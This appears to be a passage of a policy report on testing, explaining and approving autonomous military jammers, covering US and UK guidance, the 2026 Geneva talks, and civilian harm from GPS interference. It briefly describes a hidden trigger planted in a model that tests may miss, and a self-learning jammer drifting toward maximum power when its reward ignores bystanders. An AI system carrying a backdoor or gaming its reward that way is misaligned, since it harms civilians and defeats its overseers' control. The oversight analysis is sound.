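The approach depends on people who can run such tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which Air Force leaders requested, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and that each project devised its own methods. The Pentagon's operational test office had not published guidance for the whole Defense Department. Within the Department of the Air Force, nobody below the service secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department.

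The committee wanted testing to continue for as long as a system keeps learning, with instruments on fielded equipment to record how its performance changes. It also warned that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that the best available tests might not detect it before it was activated. A monitor would contain the attack if the trigger made the model exceed a limit, but not if it made the model fail to jam the attacker's radar.

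Some of this is now out of date. The December 2024 manual supplied the missing operational guidance. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a guidebook on software testing in January 2025, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February. The guidebook on autonomous systems came out that September. Guidebooks are advice, and the September one states that it is not a directive, so a programme that is short of time can set it aside. The manual binds the services, but the operational test office can approve exceptions for programmes under its oversight.

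In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry took a broader approach with Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI across the armed forces, from office software to weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. This fits the engineers' view that approval continues into service. But the publication deals with management and responsibility, so a British test engineer would still have to work out how many trials a jammer needs.

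In May 2025, while the guidance was growing, Hegseth ordered the American office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, expecting to save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and performed functions the law didn't require. The office probably did duplicate some work, since the services have their own test agencies. But those agencies belong to the services that want the equipment, and Congress created the office in 1983 to give itself and the defence secretary an independent judgment.

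The cut affects Section 3, under which the data collection and retesting that follow initial operational tests happen "as directed by" this office's director. So does any new test after a change to the state transition matrix. The services must still monitor their own systems, but the watchdog's October survey raised doubts about whether they would. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The office has 46 people to oversee testing across the whole department, so it is unlikely to follow every software update to a jammer. In most cases, the service that owns the jammer will decide whether the old test results still count.

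## The case for requiring explanation and human control

Version C could pass every trial in the test plan without anyone knowing why it once mistook a civilian radar for a hostile one. Many engineers would accept that, because a monitor outside the model limits what a mistake can do. On a stricter view, armed forces should not use a mode whose effects they can't foresee or account for afterwards, however good its test record.

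Commanders can foresee a mode's effects without knowing why it makes its choices, much as a driver can estimate a car's stopping distance without understanding the brakes. Accounting for a mistake requires records and people who can interpret them. The strictest supporters of these requirements also want the system to give understandable reasons early enough for a person to step in, which is hardest when a missile is already in flight.

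### The ICRC's position

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It considers a weapon unpredictable if forces can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) ties the ban on unpredictable weapons to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so states that accept the existing ban should find the new one hard to reject.

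Whether a jammer meets the requirement depends on where it is used as well as how it works. A commander who allows version C to run for twenty minutes over empty desert can foresee the worst it could do, but not beside a busy airport, where the jammer might misread any of a dozen radars.

The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is a lawful target only because of its use and may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Under this limit, version C could jam a missile battery's radar on its own, but not a commercial phone network that an enemy unit was using, because the unit could leave and the town would still need its phones. The jammer would still have to tell military radars from civilian ones, which version C did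 worst near airports.

### What the 2026 talks produced

The main talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. A group of governmental experts spent three years working on elements of a possible instrument and adopted them on 4 September 2026.

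The July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The day before adoption, Chile complained that explainability was no longer listed with the other three, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

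The experts did keep a requirement for human control and judgment. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told diplomats that the remaining safety measures depend on people being able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). People must therefore still be able to foresee what a system will do, but nobody is obliged to explain why it acted.

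States also disagree about what control means. The United States sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and Russia told the later meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Before the text was adopted, Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it doesn't require constant direct control or rule out autonomous self-protection within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. That describes the transport aircraft's jammer almost exactly, though Turkey didn't mention jamming.

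The elements are not binding. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should bind states. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. In the meantime, no new treaty rule will prevent an air force from fielding version C.

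### Whether the talks cover jamming

Even a binding version of the September text might not cover most electronic warfare. The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can, without an operator intervening, find and choose a target and engage it "in a way that results in loss of life". Under their wider draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system could still qualify if forces used it only to damage objects or injure people.

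The narrowing followed a long dispute. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that insisted on the word "lethal". During the final drafting, Israel welcomed an intermediate version that referred to lethal force, according to another United Nations transcript.

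A jammer that can only blind a search radar therefore seems to fall outside the text. A jammer that can make drones crash is a harder case. The group's understanding, which in den Bosch recorded before adoption, was that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. In Nijs's drone example, Alpha's jammer literally engaged a target, and people died as a result. If that jammer counts as a weapon and picks its own targets, the text appears to cover it, along with any similar jammer powerful enough to bring down an aircraft. The states that fought for the word "lethal" probably didn't expect the text to reach that far.

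The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description could also cover components merely capable of contributing to a strike. An EW receiver that passes a radar's location to an autonomous missile battery might then be part of a lethal autonomous weapon system, even though it transmits nothing. The text would cover that receiver more clearly than it covers a jammer.

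The rule on unforeseeable effects is also limited to effects "in attack", and most jamming is not legally an attack. Supporters who want to apply the rule to all jammers have to argue from broader duties, such as the constant care the Protocol requires in every military operation. This is a good argument, since a crew can hardly take care over effects it can't foresee.

### "Explainable by relevant personnel"

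American policy applies more directly to jammers, because the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons covers non-lethal force, and its design rules apply even to systems exempt from senior review. One of those rules calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

The directive does not define "explainable" or "relevant personnel". It requires personnel to be able to explain the "technologies and data sources", a phrase that need not cover a particular decision in flight. It does not require the system to explain itself to them. The duty applies to an "appropriate" degree, consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a programme office that considers jamming harmless could ask for very little.

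A jammer could meet the explanation requirement if one engineer at the manufacturer can describe how the team trained the model and where the data came from. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the pilot, the wing commander and the accident investigator must each be able to explain what the jammer did.

The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This helps the crew a little by showing them what the jammer is doing, but it doesn't show them why.

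The directive does require the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI principles. One principle, traceability, says that relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, which leaves the same question open.

### What each person needs to know

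A requirement that a system be explainable can be tested once it specifies who must know what, and when. A pilot under attack can use perhaps one symbol and a sound, while an investigator a month later may want every measurement the jammer took.

| Person and moment | What they need to know | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, before the flight | When the mode will compose a response, use a stored one or stay silent, and how to switch it off | Crews predict its behaviour in situations they haven't met |
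| Crew, during use | What it has detected, how certain the identification is, and whether it is transmitting | Busy crews report its state correctly at random moments |
| Commander, before allowing the mode | Error rates in each kind of surroundings, and which limits depend on the model's own judgment | Commanders pick out the unsuitable routes from a set of mission plans |
| Lawyer, during review | What leads the model to label an emitter military or civilian, and how strong the evidence is | A second lawyer with the same file reaches the same restrictions |
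| Engineers, after the flight | Sensor inputs, software version, active limits and every transmission | They reproduce the transmissions in a laboratory |
| Investigators, after an incident | The same record, protected from alteration, and who approved the mode on what information | People outside the programme find the cause of a planted fault |

Only the lawyer's row includes the question of why the model reaches its conclusions. Engineers can answer part of that question by experiment. They take a recording of a civilian radar that the model labelled military, change one feature at a time, and see when the label flips. If it flips when they change only the signal's strength, the model may have learned from civilian radars that its trainers always recorded from far away, and so may treat a strong signal as a sign of hostility. A lawyer who knew that would keep the mode away from airports,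 even if the overall error rate was low.

### Three requirements for version C

No official document turns the American phrase into requirements for a jammer. These show what such requirements could look like, with illustrative numbers.

1. **Prediction.** After standard training, a crew member can predict whether version C will compose a response, use a stored one or stay silent. Independent testers show 20 crew members 30 simulated situations each, a third of them near airports or borders. The jammer passes if everyone gets at least 27 right. It fails if anyone scores lower, or if three or more people get the same situation wrong, because a shared mistake points to the training or the display.
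2. **Stopping.** When a crew member operates the stop control, version C stops transmitting within half a second and the display confirms it. Testers try this 300 times in the laboratory, including with the main processor overloaded or frozen. One late stop or one false confirmation is a failure. As with the civilian radars earlier, 300 clean trials support a claim that fewer than about 1 in 100 stops would fail.
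3. **Replay.** Engineers can reproduce what version C did and find out what caused an error. Testers choose 50 transmissions at random from range flights and plant five faults in other recorded flights, such as a false position or an outdated list of hospitals. The jammer passes if all 50 transmissions come out the same and an outside team finds all five faults within two working days. A missing record is a failure.

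The replay requirement is more demanding for version D, which alters its model in flight. Its record has to include every alteration, or engineers will replay a different model from the one the jammer was using. The record may also be lost if an enemy shoots down the aircraft, so engineers will get fewer explanations from combat than from testing.

These tests check whether people have the information. Whether the information leads them to better decisions in combat is a matter for experiments.

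### Control when a response is due in under a second

Suppose a missile's guidance radar appears and the jammer has 0.8 seconds to respond. A person waiting for a light needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when it comes on. Reading an identification, questioning it and deciding takes several seconds. If version C needs approval for every response, it will respond too late or the crew will approve by reflex, without any real control.

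Humans can still approve many responses individually, because those responses are not that urgent. An escort crew may know ten minutes ahead which search radar it wants to jam, and a headquarters may have a minute's warning of approaching drones. Using that minute for human approval makes sense when diverting drones over a town, because a wrong decision there does the most lasting harm.

A supervisor with a stop control can't prevent the first transmission but can shorten it. If a crew member takes five seconds to notice that version C is jamming a neutral airport's radar, the airport loses its radar picture for about five seconds instead of for the aircraft's whole pass. If the jammer has already pushed a missile towards a village, stopping the jammer achieves nothing. The American directive defines an operator-supervised system as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable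 levels of damage occur". The same stop control might therefore make version C operator-supervised against radars but not against missiles over a town. This affects approval because the directive's self-protection exception to senior review covers only supervised systems.

Approving limits in advance works at any speed because the commander has already made the decision, but nobody knows which emitters the mode will engage. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that operators of autonomous weapons in general may not know exactly which target the weapons will hit, or when and where. The December draft's restrictions on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements were meant to compensate for this.

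A cap on the number of engagements would suit a jammer. Version C might compose five responses and then use only stored ones until the crew reset it, so that it couldn't repeat one misidentification for a whole flight. But the defence against a sixth missile would then be weaker, and an enemy who guessed the number could use decoys to exhaust the first five.

The same draft would also have stopped a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person involved, "including through real-time machine learning". Turkey's statement suggests that a similar provision survived into the final text. A version D that learned better responses within fixed limits would probably comply, but one that learned to treat a new kind of emitter as a target would not.

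When a response is due in under a second, the feasible arrangement is to approve it in advance and keep a stop control as a backup. Requiring understandable reasons before each response would leave version C unable to defend the transport against a missile, so the crew would have to depend on stored responses.

### Who is responsible when a mode exceeds its limits

Suppose version C ignores its position limit and blinds the neutral airport's approach radar, and an airliner hits a hillside. The December draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but the people and the state behind version C could be held responsible in different ways.

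The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and the 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, has an almost identical rule. The state is responsible even if no individual is guilty. But it owes compensation only if it broke a rule, and the rules on precautions judge people by what they knew or could reasonably have found out. If careful testers missed a rare fault, the state might not have broken those rules. The neutral country would do better to rely on the duty to avoid harmful interference, which concerns the result more than the care taken, though that duty has a wide exception for military radios.

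The commander's liability depends on what the engineers disclosed. Under the Protocol, an indiscriminate attack is a war crime only if someone launches it wilfully, knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who didn't know that the position limit was unreliable would not meet that test. A commander who had been told in a briefing that the limit fails when an enemy falsifies satellite navigation signals, and who sent the aircraft past the airport anyway, would likely face military discipline and could conceivably be prosecuted. The doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes superiors who fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes, fits badly here because a jammer is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

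The operator is responsible for choices they could make at the time, such as switching the mode on outside its area or ignoring a warning. Blaming them for a half-second transmission they had no time to stop would be unfair. Because a nominal supervisor is convenient to blame, there is good reason to test whether the stop control could have helped before anyone assigns fault.

Engineers and approving officials can also be at fault, for instance if they left a failed trial out of the file. The December draft applied responsibility across a weapon's whole life and called for internal investigations of possible violations. Investigators must be able to establish what the jammer received, which limits were active and who knew about the weakness. If they can't reconstruct the flight, they will struggle to tell a hidden fault from a risk the commander knowingly took.

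### Systems that work well but can't be explained

The most serious objection is that requiring explanations could exclude the systems that make the fewest mistakes. Suppose engineers offer two forms of version C. One uses a model that nobody can explain and mistakes a civilian radar for a military one once in 400 encounters. The other identifies emitters by rules that people can read and makes the same mistake once in 100. If each flight encounters 24 civilian radars, then over 100 flights the unexplained model would make about 6 mistakes and the readable rules about 24. Requiring the rules would lead to about 18 more mistakes, and might lead to the loss of aircraft as well. Russia made a general form of this argument in Geneva when it said that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Medicine also has a precedent for using treatments that nobody can explain, since doctors prescribed aspirin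 for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts.

An enemy will try to defeat a jammer, however, whereas the human body doesn't try to defeat aspirin. The figure of 1 in 400 describes the signals in the trials. If the model depends on some accidental feature of those signals, an opponent may find and exploit that feature. Engineers who don't know what the model depends on can't tell which change would break it. The readable rules might also fail, but engineers could see how.

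Explanation and performance also conflict less than the objection implies. Crews can learn to predict a model that can't explain itself, a stop control still works on it, and engineers can record and replay its flights. Supporters of explanation give up better performance only where they insist on reasons for individual identifications. Those reasons are worth requiring where one error could bring down an airliner or crash a drone into a town. Over open country, with a tested model and few things that could go wrong, a better performance record should count for more than an explanation.

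Engineers could also combine an unexplained model with readable rules, so that the jammer would compose a response only when both classified an emitter as military. The jammer would then mistake civilian radars for military ones no more often than the better of the two would alone, and people could always check one of the reasons for a transmission. The crew would be less protected, because the jammer would not respond when only one of the two classified a real threat as military.

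## How much harm electronic interference does to civilians and friendly forces

The case for lighter review depends on a jammer's mistakes being brief and reversible. The best evidence on this comes from civil aviation, because airliners automatically record what happens to their satellite navigation. Interference either drowns out the satellites' weak signals (jamming) or replaces them with false ones, so that the receiver shows the wrong position (spoofing).

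### How often aircraft lose GPS

IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, has the most useful figures. Airlines in its data programme lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and 56.1 times in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, which late records may raise. The data come directly from the aircraft of more than 300 operators, so the count doesn't depend on pilots filing reports. It includes losses caused by solar storms and reflections off buildings as well as jamming. It may miss a lot of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can appear to work normally, and IATA was still developing a way to measure it.

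Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming in IATA's incident database rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, while the automatically recorded rate of GPS loss rose by 43%. Reports may have risen faster because crews learned to recognise interference and report it. Voluntary reports also capture very little of the interference. AOPA, the American pilots' association, found 50 reports of GPS interference for 2024 and 40 for 2025 when it searched a US safety database, according to its *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*.

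Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026). It recorded 510 in the first five months of 2026, 4.5% fewer than in the same period of 2025.

Global totals are hard to compare. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. ITU slides list 127,610 affected flights in the eight months ending in June 2023. The ITU's number is larger because it came from a system that monitors the positions aircraft broadcast, and one source of interference can affect hundreds of flights.

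In March 2025, ICAO, the ITU and the International Maritime Organization issued a joint statement expressing "grave concern" and urging governments to protect satellite navigation frequencies. ICAO (2025) warned in its announcement that interference can affect aircraft far beyond the immediate area. Later that year, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board noted that interference had persisted despite the statement, according to the decisions collected in ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*.

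### Whether the effects end when the jamming does

Unlike a radar, an airliner's GPS receiver may not recover as soon as the jamming stops. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. An airliner covers roughly 400 kilometres in that time. Until the receiver recovers, the system that warns of high ground can give a false "pull up" call or fail to give a real one.

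Aircraft have backups, and they seem to work. Latvia's civil aviation agency says interference complicates some procedures but doesn't endanger flights. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 the year before. GPS losses have doubled since 2021 without an obvious rise in accidents, which supports the agency's view. But accident rates could hide a small effect, because one extra crash a year would raise the rate by less than 0.03, and the rate changes by more than that every year.

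### A crash in New Mexico

Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance with two pilots and two nurses aboard was flying to collect a patient from Ruidoso, New Mexico. The US military was jamming GPS across the region in a planned test and had published a warning. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the American accident investigators, gives the sequence:

- At 00:00:26 a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet too high. The pilot replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading.
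- Less than a minute later, the controller asked a supervisor to get the jamming stopped. The supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05.
- At 00:07:34 the aircraft's tracking data returned to normal.
- At 00:08 the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to land by sight.
- At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming, and the tracking data soon degraded again.
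- At about 00:15 the aircraft hit a mountain, and all four people died.

The investigators have not determined a cause, and their final report is due in 2027. Retired airline pilot John Cox doubts that jamming explains the crash, because losing GPS "should not result in the loss of an airplane" (WTOP's *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026)). There was no moon, and the airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service. AOPA notes that the outage ruled out both instrument approaches and may have made it harder to set the altimeter. AOPA also says this is apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. That may prove right, but the investigators have not yet established it.

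The timeline still weakens the claim that jamming is easy to undo. The people involved had published a warning and followed their procedure for stopping, yet the signal took seven minutes to return after the crew reported losing it. By then the aircraft was on a different route, and its crew soon chose to land by sight.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer who has taken part in tests at the range, thinks the Army was probably jamming GPS to drown out its own spoofed test signals so that they wouldn't mislead civilian aircraft (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026)). Jamming is the lesser danger because a pilot usually notices it at once but may trust a false position for some time, so approved limits should be tighter for deception than for jamming.

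### Flight 8243 and a ship in the Red Sea

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 is a weaker example of harm from electronic interference than its fame suggests, because something struck the aircraft as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024. The aircraft then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

Kazakh investigators reported two external impacts. In their interim findings a year later, they concluded that metal fragments resembling parts of a warhead had probably caused the damage, but they couldn't determine where the fragments came from (The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025)). President Vladimir Putin had said in October 2025 that Russian missiles aimed at Ukrainian drones exploded near the aircraft.

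Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026) reports a separate allegation that electronic warfare fully disrupted the aircraft's communications. The interim statement didn't settle this. Specialists had examined the two GPS units, but the commission was still analysing the data, according to Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*. The investigation remained open in May 2026, according to Report.az's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026). Jamming may have left the airliner in the wrong place near a nervous air defence crew, but the published findings don't establish that.

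The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. Windward, a ship-tracking company, attributed the grounding to GPS interference. That is plausible, since the ship's reported positions were wrong at the time, but tracking data can't show what the officers on the bridge saw or whether they checked their radar. The danger to shipping has grown since. In Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, the UN's disarmament researchers describe early 2026, during the war with Iran, as having the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record.

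### Mobile phones, hospitals and emergency calls

Interference has also affected mobile phone networks. Finland and Lithuania reported cases to the ITU in 2025, and in 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported more interference from Russian territory in some areas. The Board concluded that the situation had "severely impacted" safety-of-life services. It had earlier noted that jamming satellite navigation can also degrade radio stations that support humanitarian work and telephone networks, which use the satellites to keep time.

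The Board's official findings are serious, but it published no count of failed emergency calls or delayed ambulances. Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at UNIDIR quoted by Gaur, likewise describes aid workers and emergency services losing navigation and communications without giving numbers. There is even less evidence on hospitals. Hospitals have little reason to suspect a distant jammer when a pager or phone fails, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

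Some interference is criminal or accidental. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes spoofing and jamming of aviation communications as cyberattacks. Still, IATA considers armed forces the main source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation.

### Jamming one's own side

Jammers can also harm the force that uses them. In Iraq, American vehicles carried jammers to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs. The jammers interfered with troops' own radios, and the US Navy sent electronic warfare specialists to help Army units manage the problem. Western analysts reported that Russian jamming disrupted Russian units' communications in the first days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that commanders then reduced the jamming. Drone crews on both sides of that war have lost aircraft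 to friendly jammers.

Armed forces rarely publish counts of interference with friendly radios, because an enemy could use the counts to learn which radios are vulnerable. Even brief jamming can be fatal, for example if a platoon can't call for artillery or a medic during an ambush. A jammer can store a list of friendly frequencies it must never jam, but the list goes out of date when units change frequencies or allies arrive with different radios. An autonomous mode using an outdated list would jam friendly frequencies without anyone noticing until the radios failed.

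### Jamming as a sign of attack

Air forces often jam radars just before they strike, as the American-led coalition did in Iraq in 1991, so a country whose radars suddenly go blind has reason to expect an air attack. Documented cases of jamming alone leading a state to open fire are hard to find, and countries around the Baltic have responded to years of interference by complaining to a regulator. But those countries have grown used to it. A few seconds of jamming on a normally quiet border during a crisis would be more alarming, especially if the government responsible couldn't explain it because its jammer had acted without human approval. Calling jamming reversible overlooks the risk that the response to it could continue after the jamming stopped.

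### What autonomy would change

In the cases that can be traced, people chose to jam, and nobody has shown that software selected the target in any of them. The figures therefore measure how dangerous interference is, not how much danger autonomy adds. Much of the civilian harm also comes from jamming that covers a region, such as the interference that the ITU's Board noted Russia was causing deliberately to protect its infrastructure. By contrast, version C on the transport aircraft would respond to one radar at a time.

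Autonomy could lower the risk if precise responses replaced some of that area jamming. Israel has tried strict limits with people in charge. After talks with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, it committed to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. No new complaints had arrived by the Board's last meeting that year. That is encouraging, but the information came from Israel, covers only a few months and predates the war with Iran. Software could enforce the 15-minute limit more reliably than a tired crew, but it might still misjudge whether a threat is real.

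Autonomy could also raise the risk. A crew that misidentifies a radar makes one mistake in one place, but a fleet with the same software can repeat the mistake wherever that type of radar appears. Version D has a further problem because it learns from whether the threat seems to fade. If its designers don't penalise disturbance to bystanders, stronger and wider responses will tend to score better, and it may drift towards the highest power it is allowed to use.

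Interference from a jammer on a passing aircraft could also be harder to stop. The controllers in New Mexico knew whom to call, but such a jammer may finish before anyone traces the source. The disturbance would then be short, but nobody would learn from it.

### Records that could settle the dispute

Both sides are arguing about the harm autonomous modes would add, so they need to compare these modes with the jamming that people already do. Each group below could collect part of the evidence.

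| Who would collect it | What they would record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The air force | Time, place, frequency and power of each transmission, and whether a person or the software chose it | Which disturbances the jammer could have caused |
| Airlines, airports and phone companies | When equipment failed and how long it took to recover | How much harm followed, including harm that outlasted the jamming |
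| Friendly units | Lost radio links and drones, with times | How often the jammer hit its own side |
| Testers | What the mode would have transmitted during silent running | Mistakes it would have made, without anyone suffering them |

Civilians lose signals for many reasons besides jamming, so the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose civilian receivers along a route are disturbed in 6 of every 1,000 ten-minute periods when no jammer is transmitting, 15 when version A transmits, and 12 when version C does. Version A then adds 9 disturbed periods per 1,000 and version C adds 6, a third fewer.

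With only 1,000 periods for each version, chance could easily produce that gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, analysts would need about 23,000 periods per version, or more than 3,800 hours of jamming each. Self-protection jammers transmit in short bursts and would take years to accumulate that much. An air force could start with the jammers that defend a city or a base against drones, because they can run for hours and civilians have the most to lose from their interference.

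## When a changed behaviour needs new approval, and how far war can shorten it

Analysts may need thousands of hours of records to compare two versions of a jammer, and engineers could change the software several times before the analysts finish. After each change, someone has to decide whether the old approval still covers the jammer. A full review of every change would leave crews flying with outdated protection, but without any full reviews, an approval could cover a jammer quite unlike the one officials examined.

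### Three tests for a changed system

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review when a modified system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved system and the difference takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The need for review therefore depends on the breadth of that approval as well as the size of the change. If officials had approved version C for self-protection over open country, using the same software beside airports would need another review before development and again before fielding. If they had approved it for self-protection anywhere, the move would probably not need a new review. A service that wants to avoid repeat reviews therefore has a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start.

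The rule covers only modified versions of systems that have already passed senior review. If a jammer was exempt as non-lethal, the service only has to check whether the modified jammer still qualifies for the exemption. The rule also doesn't apply when the jammer stays the same but the enemy changes. The service then has to rely on its separate duty to monitor the system and notice when new conditions call for more testing.

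An update to a jammer can need a lawyer's attention without going back to senior officials, because the threshold for legal review is lower. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Under Army rules, soldiers who modify a fielded system invalidate its legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects.

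By contrast, the September 2026 counter-drone memorandum bars services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. The restriction applies only to counter-drone equipment and doesn't limit legal reviews.

The words "new risk" could be read too narrowly. Suppose engineers retrain a counter-drone jammer, and it now mistakes civilian emitters for hostile ones once in 12 encounters instead of once in 200. An official in a hurry could argue that the change created no new risk because the jammer already made such mistakes. It would be more sensible to treat a risk nearly 17 times as large as a new one. A safety engineer could also argue that retrained software is a different configuration, so the restriction doesn't apply.

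Article 36 of Additional Protocol I doesn't define "new". Buchan's view that a material change can make an existing system new is helpful but leaves open what counts as material. Reviews of cyber tools offer a more usable test. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) reports that the Tallinn Manual 2.0 calls for another review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that don't alter the tool's operational effects. For a jammer, this test depends mainly on effects outside the aircraft. A one-line change to the power ceiling could double the area it disturbs, while engineers might alter every number in a model without changing which emitters it jams or how.

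The table applies each test to a routine change in each version. It assumes the jammer has already passed senior review and, for the memorandum, that it defends a base against drones.

| Routine change | Directive: "substantially differ" | Memorandum: "material change" | Article 36: "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: people add a checked response to one more military radar | No. The algorithm, mission and kind of target are the same | No, if power and frequency stay within what safety reviewers examined | No. It is another entry in a method that lawyers have reviewed |
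| Version B: engineers retrain the model that picks a stored response | Probably not, if the approval allowed for retraining and the error rate holds | Yes, if the model now misreads more civilian signals | Usually not, because the possible responses are the same, but more errors could change the effects |
| Version C: engineers retrain the model that composes responses | Probably, unless the approval rests on limits outside the model that have not changed | Yes, if it can now cause effects that nobody has tested | Yes, if the effects change in kind or reach |
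| Version D: the jammer adjusts its own model in flight | Unclear. The algorithm changes, but nobody submits a modified version | Unclear. The risk can grow, but nobody asks for a review | Yes for the decision to let it learn, probably not for each adjustment |

An upgrade from B to C would cross all three thresholds, because the jammer would start transmitting responses that nobody has examined. The uncertain entries mostly concern retraining, and approvers could settle many of them by setting numerical limits in the original approval. For example, the approval might require another review only if the retrained model makes more mistakes than the old one on a fixed set of civilian signals.

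### A jammer that changes without an update

All three tests depend on someone proposing a change, and with version D nobody does. The jammer's behaviour can shift slightly from what was approved during a single flight, without any engineer releasing new software.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose version D starts by mistaking one civilian radar in 200 for a military one, and each flight's learning raises that rate by 5%. Nobody would call one such increase substantial, but after 30 flights the rate would be 4.3 times as high (1.05³⁰), or about one in 46. Testers have to compare each day's model with the version that officials approved, because comparing it with the previous day's would never give them a reason to stop.

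The directive partly covers this. Before an autonomous weapon system passes its second senior review, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could lead to failures. This suits version D well, because its data inputs alter it. But the requirement is part of the senior review, so a jammer exempt from that review is subject only to the directive's more general monitoring rule.

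A Pentagon rule reported by MeriTalk suggests a stricter approach, because it requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Its drafters had coding assistants in mind rather than jammers, but if the same principle applied to version D, a person would have to approve each adjustment, which would effectively end learning in flight.

### Forbidding, freezing or bounding the learning

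The simplest option is to forbid learning in use, so that version D flies as version C and engineers retrain the model on the ground. The aircraft then cannot improve during its first encounter with an unfamiliar radar, but it can still compose a response within its limits.

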